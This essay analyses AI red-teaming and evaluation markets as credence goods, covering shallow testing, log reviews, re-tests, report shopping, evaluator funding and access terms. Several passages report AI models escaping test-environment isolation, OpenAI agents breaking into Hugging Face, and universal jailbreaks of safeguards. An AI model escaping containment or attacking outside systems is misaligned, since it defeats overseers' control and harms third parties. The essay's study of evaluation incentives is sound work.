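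A redacted report can still be useful. In a sample answer for STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues black out a pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but still say how difficult the question was compared with the rest of the test. If even that would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body and include that body's statement in its report. A red team could publish the hours it spent on each kind of attack and have someone else confirm them from the logs.

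Logs are fairly easy to keep when software carries out the attacks. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) records the prompt, response, scores and timing of every attack, and links each vulnerability or safety failure it finds to the full conversation. A buyer that receives only these findings would not see the attacks that failed, so its contract should cover the underlying records. Human testers leave a less complete record, because an expert may consider and reject an idea without typing anything.

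Even occasional reviews of the logs could change a tester's incentives. In the earlier example, a buyer orders one test a year and detects only 5% of shallow searches. The tester then needs a profit of about $222,000 a job to stay honest, which makes thorough work too expensive to buy. If an independent expert reviewed the logs of one job in five, chosen at random after the work was done, and always recognised a shallow search, the detection probability would rise to 24% and the profit needed would fall to about $46,000. The price would then be about $166,000 for work worth $200,000. If each review cost $10,000, it would add an average of $2,000 per job.

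Real reviewers would miss some shallow searches. They should find it easier to catch a tester who bills 300 hours for 30 hours of work than one who spends 300 hours on unimaginative attacks. A reviewer could also be lazy, though a second reviewer can check the same log and compare conclusions. Someone then has to act on the reviewers' findings. In laboratory markets for credence goods, letting customers verify which service they received has done surprisingly little to improve sellers' behaviour.

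### Records that outlast the engagement

A tester may learn months after an engagement that something was wrong with its own equipment. In October 2026, after models in supposedly closed test environments had reached real systems, the cybersecurity publication SC Media ran a column on what buyers should be able to find out about such problems. The columnist argues that contracts cover the individual engagement but neglect the infrastructure that many clients share, and proposes three additions to them.

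The first is a dated record of every run. It would identify the version of the test environment, the network access the run actually had, the targets, the model and its safeguard settings, whether other clients shared the environment, and where the tester stored the evidence. The buyer would need this record even if the tester promised that the environment was isolated, because that promise could turn out to be false.

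The second is a duty to tell the buyer about a serious defect in any shared environment its tests used, even if the tester finds the defect while working for someone else. The columnist would limit this to material defects in configurations the buyer's runs used, so that clients do not hear about every bug. The notice should list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity and the evidence still missing.

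The third is a right to have past runs checked. When a defect is found, the buyer could ask the tester which old runs used the faulty configuration. According to the columnist, frontier laboratories can typically get this answer from their testers, but smaller customers may not. The right would also give testers a reason to keep usable records from the start, since old logs expire and the people who ran a test may not be the ones who maintain the environment.

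The proposal is mainly about containment, but it also affects how far a buyer can rely on a clean report. Suppose the retailer's tester attacks a copy of the refund tool 300 times and fails every time. Three months later, the tester discovers that a configuration error made the copy reject all refunds. The 300 failures therefore put no bound on how often attacks on the real tool would succeed. The retailer could use a run record to identify which tests to repeat, but without one it might keep relying on the faulty report.

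The record would also show which model and settings the tester examined, which would help settle the disputes over versions that make warranties hard to enforce. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold, and a buyer needs the same information to know when that has happened.

A run record is much weaker evidence of effort, because a tester could document 30 trivial attacks perfectly. A tester questioned about its own mistakes, possibly at the risk of a claim for damages, could also be tempted to edit the record first. To prevent that, the tester could give the buyer a cryptographic fingerprint of the record at the end of each day. The fingerprint would reveal none of the attacks, but if the record were changed later, the two would no longer match.

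## The view that expert buyers can judge the work themselves

On this view, red teaming is a credence good only for buyers without expertise. A company with its own red team can judge an outside tester's work roughly as one garage owner judges another's repair, because its staff break AI systems for a living. A log of 50,000 prompts is of little use to a retailer that can't tell a clever attack from a clumsy one, but the retailer can solve this problem by hiring experts.

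### What an in-house team can check

The in-house team knows which tools the agent can call, so before anyone signs a contract it can write a scope that includes the refund tool and ask each bidder how they would attack that tool. Later it can question the tester's method, rerun the attacks that worked, and try its own attacks on parts of the system the tester reported as clean.

An expert buyer can also compare the tester's findings with its own. Suppose the buyer's in-house team has found ten flaws and kept them secret. The outside tester reports eight flaws, four of which are on the secret list. Since the tester found four of the ten known flaws, it probably finds about 40% of all flaws, so its eight findings suggest a total of about 20 (10 × 8 ÷ 4). The two teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way,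 by tagging some and counting the tagged fish in a second catch.

The estimate is reliable only if the two teams search independently. If both start from the same collection of jailbreaks, seven of the eight findings might be on the list. The formula would then give about 11 flaws, the number already found, even if there were 20.

Large AI companies have the staff for such checks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on Microsoft's experience of attacking more than 100 of its own products. Unlike a retailer buying its first test, a team with that experience knows roughly how many flaws to expect in a new chatbot. Even so, the paper acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red teaming works.

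OpenAI describes three jobs for outsiders. Some run their own evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as those in biology and hacking. Some review OpenAI's methods, so each side checks the other. Others are specialists who try the model on real tasks from their field. Government experts have also tested its products. In July 2025 a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, looked for new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI presents this testing as an addition to its internal testing.

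Companies wrote these accounts about themselves, and there seems to be no published count of how often in-house staff have caught an outside tester skimping. The laboratories' expertise also didn't prevent Irregular's configuration error from causing incidents at four of them in 2026. OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and handles their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, arrangements that an expert buyer could have examined beforehand.

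### Which signs of quality can a weak tester fake?

Buyers without a red team can at least use a checklist, such as OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026). According to Help Net Security, its warning signs include stock jailbreak libraries passed off as original work, claims of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that examine what the model writes but not what its tools do. Under the criteria, buyers should also distrust scores given without an explanation of how the vendor judged severity. They should instead ask for specific rates, such as how often an agent makes an unsafe tool call, and for logs that let them replay an attack step by step.

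A sign of quality is useful only if a weak tester would struggle to produce it. The table's first column lists signs of strength from the criteria, and the other two give ways a tester might fake each one and ways a buyer might respond.

| Sign of a strong tester | How a weak tester could imitate it | What the buyer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible attacks over several turns | Replay a script that worked on another system | Choose the target on the day |
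| Novel findings | Reword a published jailbreak | Compare the finding with public collections |
| Human checks of serious findings | Have a junior employee approve the software's verdict | Question the person who checked |
| Tests of systems that keep memory | Demonstrate one prepared attack | Supply a test agent with its own memory and tools |
| Findings linked to business harm | Have a language model write the explanation | Ask what an attacker would gain, and how |

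Vendors can avoid the warning signs even more easily, for example by deleting "complete coverage" from their websites. Novel findings are probably the hardest sign to fake, but only if the buyer can recognise novelty, which takes some of the expertise the checklist was supposed to replace.

Even a demanding trial would mainly show how skilled a firm is. A capable firm could send its best people to the trial and junior employees to the job, so the criteria are a better defence against adverse selection than against moral hazard.

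The German testing firm usd makes other objections in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026). It argues that the criteria divide simple from advanced systems too crudely, because even a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real actions. It also says the criteria give too much prominence to automated tools and too little attention to the websites, apps and databases around the model. usd sells manual testing, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing the emphasis on tools. OWASP's *AI security testing* supports the point about surrounding software, since it lists conventional security testing as one of three strategies for testing an AI system.

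### Re-testing and second opinions

In the reputation example, a tester saves $100,000 by skimping on a yearly job, and thorough work is affordable only if the buyer detects at least 14% of shallow searches. Suppose the buyer would normally notice 5%, and a re-test by its in-house team catches 60% of the rest. If the team re-tests a share r of engagements, the detection probability is

q = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 × r = 0.05 + 0.57r

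This reaches 14% when r is about 0.16, so re-testing about one engagement in six is enough if the tester can't predict which one.

At that rate, however, the buyer gains almost nothing. The tester still needs a profit of about $77,000 a job, which makes the price about $197,000 for work worth $200,000. Over six jobs the buyer gains about $20,000, so it loses money if the one re-test costs more than that. If the buyer re-tests half of all jobs, the price falls to about $153,000, and the buyer comes out ahead as long as each re-test costs less than about $94,000. Occasional checking may therefore leave the buyer worse off than frequent checking.

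A re-test can also be unfair to a good tester. In the first worked example, half of all systems had a serious flaw, which a thorough search found 80% of the time and a shallow search 20% of the time. If an equally thorough in-house team re-tests the systems reported clean, it will find a serious flaw in 36% of those the shallow testers passed and 13% of those the thorough testers passed. A missed flaw is therefore weak evidence that the tester searched shallowly, and the team must also check how the tester searched. If the buyer wrongly drops a thorough tester after one re-test in ten, the tester gains less from staying honest, so the buyer has to re-test about one engagement in four, rather than one in six, to keep the tester honest.

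A buyer with too few staff can hire a second tester instead. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky in which experts can secretly skip diagnosis. Customers look for two experts who give the same advice, because there are so many possible treatments that an expert who guesses will almost never match another. But if every expert were diligent, no customer would pay for a second opinion, and the experts could stop being diligent. The model therefore predicts that some cheating always remains. A red-team buyer faces the same temptation to stop checking a tester with a good record, which is a reason to fix the rate of re-tests in advance.

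Agreement between testers is weaker evidence in red teaming than in the model, because two lazy testers can easily agree that a system has no serious flaws. A second opinion reveals a shallow search only if the second tester finds a flaw the first missed or examines the first tester's work.

The evidence on second opinions is mixed. In one laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, second opinions made correct treatment more likely. In another, they reduced unnecessary treatment but made the market more efficient only when they were cheap. In a field experiment, a patient with healthy teeth visited 180 Swiss dentists. He told some of them that he had put his x-ray on a website and was waiting for other dentists' advice. Of those dentists, 27% recommended unnecessary treatment, compared with 29% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A vague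 mention of other advice may be a weaker threat than a contract that provides for random re-tests.

### When expert buyers protect the others

The retailer might hope to benefit from other buyers' expertise. In Salop and Stiglitz's *Bargains and Ripoffs* (1977), as Varian (1980) summarises it in *A Model of Sales*, informed consumers know every shop's price and always go to a cheap one, while uninformed consumers choose at random. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, explain how informed consumers can protect uninformed ones: if enough customers compare offers, shops have to compete for them, and a shop that can't tell its customers apart must give everyone the same deal.

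The same could happen in red teaming. Suppose a tester does one job a year, each time for a different buyer, and any buyer that catches it skimping warns all the others. One buyer in six is an expert that always re-tests. If the tester can't tell which buyers are experts, it again has about a 14% chance of being caught, and the non-experts get thorough work without checking anything. If it can tell, it will work hard for the experts, which would catch it skimping 62% of the time, and skimp for the others, which would catch it 5% of the time.

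A tester can usually tell whether a buyer such as the retailer has expertise. Schwartz and Wilde distinguish mass sales from individual deals, such as the sale of a new car, where the seller spends enough time with each customer to judge what they know. A red-team engagement starts with meetings about scope, where a tester will soon notice whether anyone on the buyer's staff has attacked an AI system before. Schwartz and Wilde did not think discrimination was a serious problem even for new cars, partly because so many magazines rated them, but red-team buyers have no comparable guide to engagements. Inexpert buyers should be better protected when they use automated testing platforms, which sell much the same product to everyone.

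Research on credence goods has found many sellers who treat informed customers better. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, people with a doctor in the family were substantially less likely to have surgery, and in China patients who showed some knowledge of antibiotics received fewer prescriptions for them. The comparison of families can't rule out other differences between them, but an experiment with 348 taxi rides in Athens is more direct. Drivers took passengers who said they didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those of apparent locals. They overcharged passengers who also seemed unfamiliar with the fares 22% of the time, compared with 6% for the others, so the locals' knowledge evidently did not protect passengers who lacked it.

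A little expertise can hurt a buyer. In an experiment with German computer repair shops, secret shoppers who suggested the correct fault paid about the same as those who suggested nothing, while those who suggested a wrong one paid twice as much. The retailer could similarly read about jailbreaks and order a large test of the chat window when the danger is in the refund tool.

For expert buyers to protect other buyers, their needs must also be similar. A laboratory may push a tester to get better at finding biological dangers, but that won't help the retailer with refunds. Even where expert buyers protect others, too few companies may become experts. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that in such markets some consumers rely on other people's efforts to stay informed, although everyone would gain if more of them made the effort.

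### Cheaper attacks and cheaper checks

Automated attack tools make it cheaper both to run a shallow test and to check for one. Forrester distinguishes sending prompts in bulk from "agentic red teaming", in which AI agents adapt their attacks to the system's responses. Under OWASP's criteria, a serious vendor should also be able to connect its tests to the buyer's software release process, so that old attacks run again whenever the system changes.

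There seem to be no good public figures for how much these tools have reduced the cost of re-testing, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose automation cuts the cost of a shallow engagement from $20,000 to $5,000, while a thorough one still costs $120,000. Skimping now saves the tester $115,000 instead of $100,000, and the buyer must detect 16% of shallow searches instead of 14%. But if the buyer can also re-test every engagement with software for $5,000, and this catches 20% of the shallow searches it would otherwise miss, detection rises from 5% to 24%. The buyer then pays about $178,000, including the re-test, for work worth $200,000, so the re-test more than offsets the tester's greater incentive to skimp.

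The tester can respond by running the same software before delivering the report. The buyer's re-test will then find nothing new, and detection falls back to 5%. To prevent this, the buyer has to keep some of its attacks private or have people do part of the re-testing.

The result also depends on whether the tools can do skilled work. If they reduce the cost of a thorough engagement to $50,000, skimping saves only $45,000, and the buyer notices 5% of shallow searches anyway, which is enough to deter the tester from skimping. usd doubts that tools have reached this point. It says they handle standard checks well but can't yet match experts at creative attacks on a particular system.

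### Costs, blind spots and outside readers

An in-house team is expensive for a company that rarely buys tests. If two specialists cost $500,000 a year, a laboratory that commissions 20 tests a year would pay $25,000 to check each one, but the retailer would pay the full $500,000 to check one. It could instead hire a consultant for a week, but it would have the same difficulty judging the consultant.

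Experts can also share blind spots. CSET notes that a red team's assumptions limit what it can find, and an in-house team that judges outsiders by its own habits may hire testers who think the same way. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. If a buyer and its tester both treated an agent this way, comparing their work might not reveal what they had missed.

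A buyer's in-house expertise is even less useful to readers of the report who distrust the buyer. An insurer that doubts a developer's claims about its own model has no more reason to believe the developer's opinion of the tester it hired. The developer's experts also know better than anyone where the system is weak, and could exclude those areas from the test.

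## The view that many buyers prefer a lenient tester

Warranties, log reviews and re-tests help a buyer who wants a thorough search, but some buyers may not want one. Suppose the retailer's insurer asks for a red-team report before the refund agent goes live. A serious finding would delay the launch, so the retailer gains if the tester doesn't look very hard.

A buyer that prefers a lenient tester can misuse or block the remedies meant to make testing thorough. It can give repeat business to whichever tester finds least, refuse to pay bonuses for findings, and forbid the tester to disclose how it searched. In the usual account of credence goods, the seller cheats the customer, but here the tester and the buyer both get what they want, and the insurer relies on a cursory search.

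### Testing to repair and testing to show

A buyer may pay for red teaming to find flaws it can fix, or to get a document that will satisfy a customer, a regulator or its own board. One company can easily have both aims, because its engineers want to know what is broken while its sales staff want something to send to clients.

The earlier invented figures show how the same company could want a thorough search in one case and a weak one in another. On those figures, thorough testing costs $100,000 more than shallow testing and turns up a serious flaw in 40% of engagements rather than 10%. Let L be the loss the retailer itself avoids by learning of a flaw in time, and B the cost to the retailer of losing or delaying its clean report. Thorough testing is worth buying only if

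0.3 × (L − B) > $100,000, or L > B + $333,000

Suppose a flaw in the refund agent would do $2 million of damage, but shoppers would bear three-quarters of it, so L is $500,000. If nobody outside the company will see the report, B is zero and the retailer orders the thorough search. If a bad report would delay a launch and cost the retailer $500,000, the thorough search is worthwhile only if L exceeds $833,000, so the retailer prefers the shallow one.

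The two motives do little harm if the retailer pays for a thorough private test, fixes the flaws it finds, and then buys a light test for the insurer. The insurer then gets a weak report about a fairly sound system. The danger is greater when the retailer will pay for only one test and the insurer will read the report.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 serve both purposes. One of the assessors, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models. According to ITPro, the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

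### Ways to shop for a result

Report shopping means choosing testers, or choosing among their reports, to get a favourable result. A buyer can do it in at least five ways:

- It can hire a tester known for short lists of findings.
- It can narrow the scope, for instance to the chat window.
- It can allow too little time.
- It can end the contract early, once the tester gets close to something serious.
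- It can commission several reports and withhold the bad ones.

A clean report is weaker evidence of safety when the buyer can withhold other reports. Suppose a tester misses a critical flaw 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If a buyer whose system has the flaw commissions three independent reports, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If half of all systems have such a flaw and the buyer shows only its best report, the chance that a system with a clean report is flawed is 0.66/(1 + 0.66), or about 40%. If the buyer commissions only one report, that chance is 0.3/(1 + 0.3), or about 23%. The table extends these invented figures.

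| Reports commissioned | Chance that a flawed system gets at least one clean report | Chance of a flaw behind the clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 51% | 34% |
| 3 | 66% | 40% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 49% |

If a buyer commissions ten reports and publishes only the clean one, that report is almost no evidence that the system has no flaw. But if a buyer had to publish all three of its reports and all were clean, the chance of a flaw would be under 3%. Three engagements can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on whether the reader knows about all of them.

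None of the testers in this example is lenient. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) studied the same problem in credit ratings in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*. In their model, a company that issues a security can collect several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Each agency's forecast is unbiased, but the disclosed rating can be too high because the company selected it.

The company gains more from shopping for ratings when the agencies disagree more. If three unbiased ratings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of one point, the highest is on average about 0.85 points too high, and if the standard deviation is five points, it is about 4.2 points too high. Agencies give simple assets similar ratings, so shopping around gains little, but they disagree enough about complex assets to make it worthwhile. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings became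 inflated only shortly before the financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They thought the inflation began because assets had become more complex.

If the model also applies to red teaming, buyers should gain most from shopping for reports on the AI systems that most need testing. Any two competent testers will probably agree about a chatbot that gives opening hours, but they may find quite different things in an agent with memory, tools and access to payments. More competition among testers would make this worse, because a buyer would have more reports to choose from. The analogy is imperfect because an issuer can do little about a bad rating except hide it, while a red-team buyer can repair the flaw. Testers may also share blind spots. If all three always missed the same flaws, the second and third reports would add nothing and the chance of a flaw would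 stay at 23%.

Cutting testing time can do more damage than hiding reports. Suppose a tester has a 70% chance of finding the flaw in 20 working days, with the same chance each day until it is found. In four days, the tester would have only a 21% chance of finding it. A single clean report from a four-day test would leave a 44% chance of a flaw, which is higher than the chance left by the best of three reports from 20-day tests.

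Real tests can be that short. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A short test gives the report's users weak evidence whatever the reason for it, but it isn't proof that the buyer wanted a lenient test, because a laboratory racing a competitor would cut the time too.

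### Who paid the evaluators in 2026

Testers who depend on laboratories for income have a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who gives an unfavourable report may worry, "Is my business going to dry up?"

METR, the nonprofit that tests how far AI models can act on their own, has avoided this kind of dependence. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. That month it also reported on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said it had taken no payment from OpenAI for the work. Philanthropy was already funding some of this kind of testing in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, a group of donors, committed about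 $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND (RAND, 2024).

METR has its own funding but still needs the laboratories' cooperation. It disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has also struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised.

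Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which measures models' performance on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, according to CNBC. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by users' preferences, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its revenue comes from selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, and had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million by December 2025. Both firms mostly measure how useful models are, which isn't red teaming, but a firm that sells services to the companies it ranks has the same conflict of interest.

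Anthropic has used both kinds of funding. It said it would pay directly for work by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, because the work was urgent. In the long term, it said, the money should come from "pooled or government sources". NPR notes that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and that the two companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases.

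### What the evaluators had to accept

A laboratory that doesn't pay its evaluators can still decide what they see and publish. The table compares four arrangements from late 2026. The Anthropic terms come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, except those for Apollo Research, which come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

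| Evaluator and laboratory | Access | Laboratory's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, with access close to that of employees | Cannot block a report, but can ask to remove a few defined kinds of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and employees | Can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
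| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and internal tests | Can ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Must give permission to publish |

OpenAI's terms disappointed people who remembered that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects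 to deepen the relationships over time.

These restrictions may be innocent, since a laboratory has real secrets to protect, and a company that only wanted leniency would have chosen other testers. Even thezvi, who thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

Some of the terms also make it easier to spot a buyer shopping for a lenient tester, and they let readers trust a report less when they know what is missing. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

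### The October dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that examined OpenAI's records.

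OpenAI and the fired employees disagree about why they were dismissed. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had done wrong. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. They called the reasons pretexts and warned that colleagues would now be afraid to work closely with outsiders.

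OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. METR declined to comment.

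Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. The effect on other employees is harder to observe. If they become more cautious for any reason, an evaluator will get fewer hints about where to look, and its search will be shallower even though the contract hasn't changed.

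### Changing who chooses and pays

If the buyer's power over the tester is the problem, someone else could pay the tester. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would have to meet eligibility rules and rotate between companies, and they would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

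Five companies paying those amounts would raise between $50 million and $250 million, so the fund could support several organisations of METR's size. Testers would also no longer fear losing their largest client over one bad report. But METR already takes no payment from laboratories and still has a reason to stay on good terms with them, so a fund would have to secure access as well as money. The plan also suits only very large buyers. If the retailer spent $1 million on its agent, its 0.05% contribution would be $500, which wouldn't pay for even the cheapest test.

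A third party could instead assign the tester while the buyer pays. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, with funding from public budgets and industry fees. They compared nine auditing regimes in areas such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, checks were expensive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Stein and colleagues think the most safety-critical tests of AI models meet these conditions. They described what governments have done but did not measure whether the regimes worked.

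The retailer couldn't pick a lenient tester if someone else, such as its insurer, assigned one. It could still narrow the scope of the test or cut the time unless the insurer set those too. A tester that gets its jobs by rotation has no reason to please the buyer, but it also has no reason to work hard unless someone judges its work and sends fewer jobs to poor testers. Researchers have run field trials of changes like these in other inspection markets. Licensing testers, as California and some members of Congress want to do, would exclude the worst ones but wouldn't by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient licensed tester.

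With registration, the buyer would still choose and pay the tester, but others could see that a report had been withheld. Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them for much the same reason. When the parties sign a contract, a registry could record the tester, the version of the system, the scope and the planned end date. An insurer shown one clean report could then see that the retailer had commissioned three on the same version and ask for the other two. The registry would also show whether a contract had ended early. Entries could omit the attacks, so registration would reveal much less to criminals than publishing logs would.

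The registry should distinguish a second opinion on an unchanged system from a re-test after a repair. Both can produce a bad report followed by a clean one, and a registry that made re-tests after repairs look suspicious would discourage testing. A buyer could still evade the registry by holding an informal rehearsal, or by having its own staff find the weak areas before it agrees on a scope. Registration works best against withheld reports and tests that are ended early. It does little about a lenient tester hired openly for a narrow job.

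### When losses make buyers want the truth

Defenders of the present system can reply that a clean report doesn't stop an attacker. If criminals trick the retailer's agent into issuing refunds, the retailer loses its own money. A company that expects to bear such losses would rather have a tester find the flaws before an attacker does.

OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack somewhat supports this reply. It let METR and Redwood examine internal records, and their report described the scale of the attack and the agents' misconduct in unflattering detail. Undisclosed problems can also lead to lawsuits. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was just one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

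Yet Hugging Face had already made the attack public when OpenAI invited the investigators in, so a lenient report would have hidden little. A company with a launch next week is in a different position, because an unfavorable report would certainly hurt it right away, while an attack may never happen. A company may also want to know the truth without wanting others to know it.

The reply is strongest when the buyer bears most of the damage. If the whole $2 million loss fell on the retailer, it would want the thorough search even with a $500,000 launch at stake. So a retailer has more reason to hire a strict tester if its agent can give away the company's money than if the agent can only leak shoppers' addresses.

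## Do missed flaws come to light, and can they be traced to the tester?

Reputation and liability can keep a tester thorough only if someone eventually notices shallow work. In the earlier example of a buyer that orders one test a year, an affordable price can keep the tester honest only if the buyer detects at least 14% of shallow searches. People who expect cheap testing to win the market assume the actual detection rate is lower.

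A missed flaw hurts the tester only after five steps. Someone must find the flaw, and the buyer must learn of it. The buyer must then establish that the flaw was within the agreed scope, that it already existed in the version tested, and that a careful tester would have found it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shallow search leaves a serious flaw in 40% of systems and that each step succeeds 80% of the time. The detection probability is then 0.4 × 0.8^5, or about 13%, just short of what the yearly buyer needs. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the probability drops to 3%, roughly the minimum for a laboratory that orders a test every three months.

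### What people find after release

Someone will probably break any widely used model. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. A break after release is therefore only weak evidence that the model was poorly tested beforehand, because a thoroughly tested model would probably have been broken too.

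How long a break took is more informative. UK AISI attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, to get answers about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. A tester would have had little excuse for missing the public weakness, but might have missed the new attack only because time ran out.

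An invented example shows how much one can infer about a search from a flaw it missed. Suppose an expert needs T hours on average to find a certain flaw and has the same chance of success in every hour. A search of h hours then misses it with probability e^(−h/T). The table compares 300 and 30 hours of work on the relevant kind of attack.

| Average time to find the flaw | Chance that 300 hours miss it | Chance that 30 hours miss it |
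|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Almost zero | 5% |
| 100 hours | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 hours | 74% | 97% |

The 30-hour search is about 15 times as likely as the 300-hour search to miss a 100-hour flaw, so a buyer who learns of such a missed flaw has good reason to suspect shallow work. Either search would probably have missed a 1,000-hour flaw. The buyer can therefore only use this reasoning if they know how hard the flaw was to find, and attackers don't usually publish how long they spent. Even UK AISI's seven hours is one skilled team's time on one system, so it is only a rough guide to the average.

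Blame is harder to assign when a flaw may fall outside the scope of the test. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies defend some categories much better than others, he said, so a model can look robust in its system card until people on Twitter post its toxic answers. If the contract covered only biological misuse, the tester's clean report would still be accurate.

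The safeguards can also change after testing. The Decoder reports that UK AISI could not check the final version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, so if someone breaks that version, the flaw may have nothing to do with the institute's earlier work.

The buyer may also never hear of a flaw that someone has found, because a criminal who can make the retailer's agent pay refunds has good reason to keep quiet. And some flaws are hard to find without a tester's access. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), BrainAI Pro's summary of an OpenAI post, says that in-depth access and non-public resources from OpenAI helped UK AISI find failures that outside attackers would have had more trouble reproducing. If a tester barely uses that kind of access, outsiders are unlikely to find the flaws it missed.

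### The test-environment failures of 2026

The evidence on whether testers' mistakes surface is better when the mistake is a badly configured test. In 2026, after an incident in which no outside tester was at fault, several organisations published dates and numbers for such failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the incident, a July attack on Hugging Face, took place during OpenAI's internal evaluations, after its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

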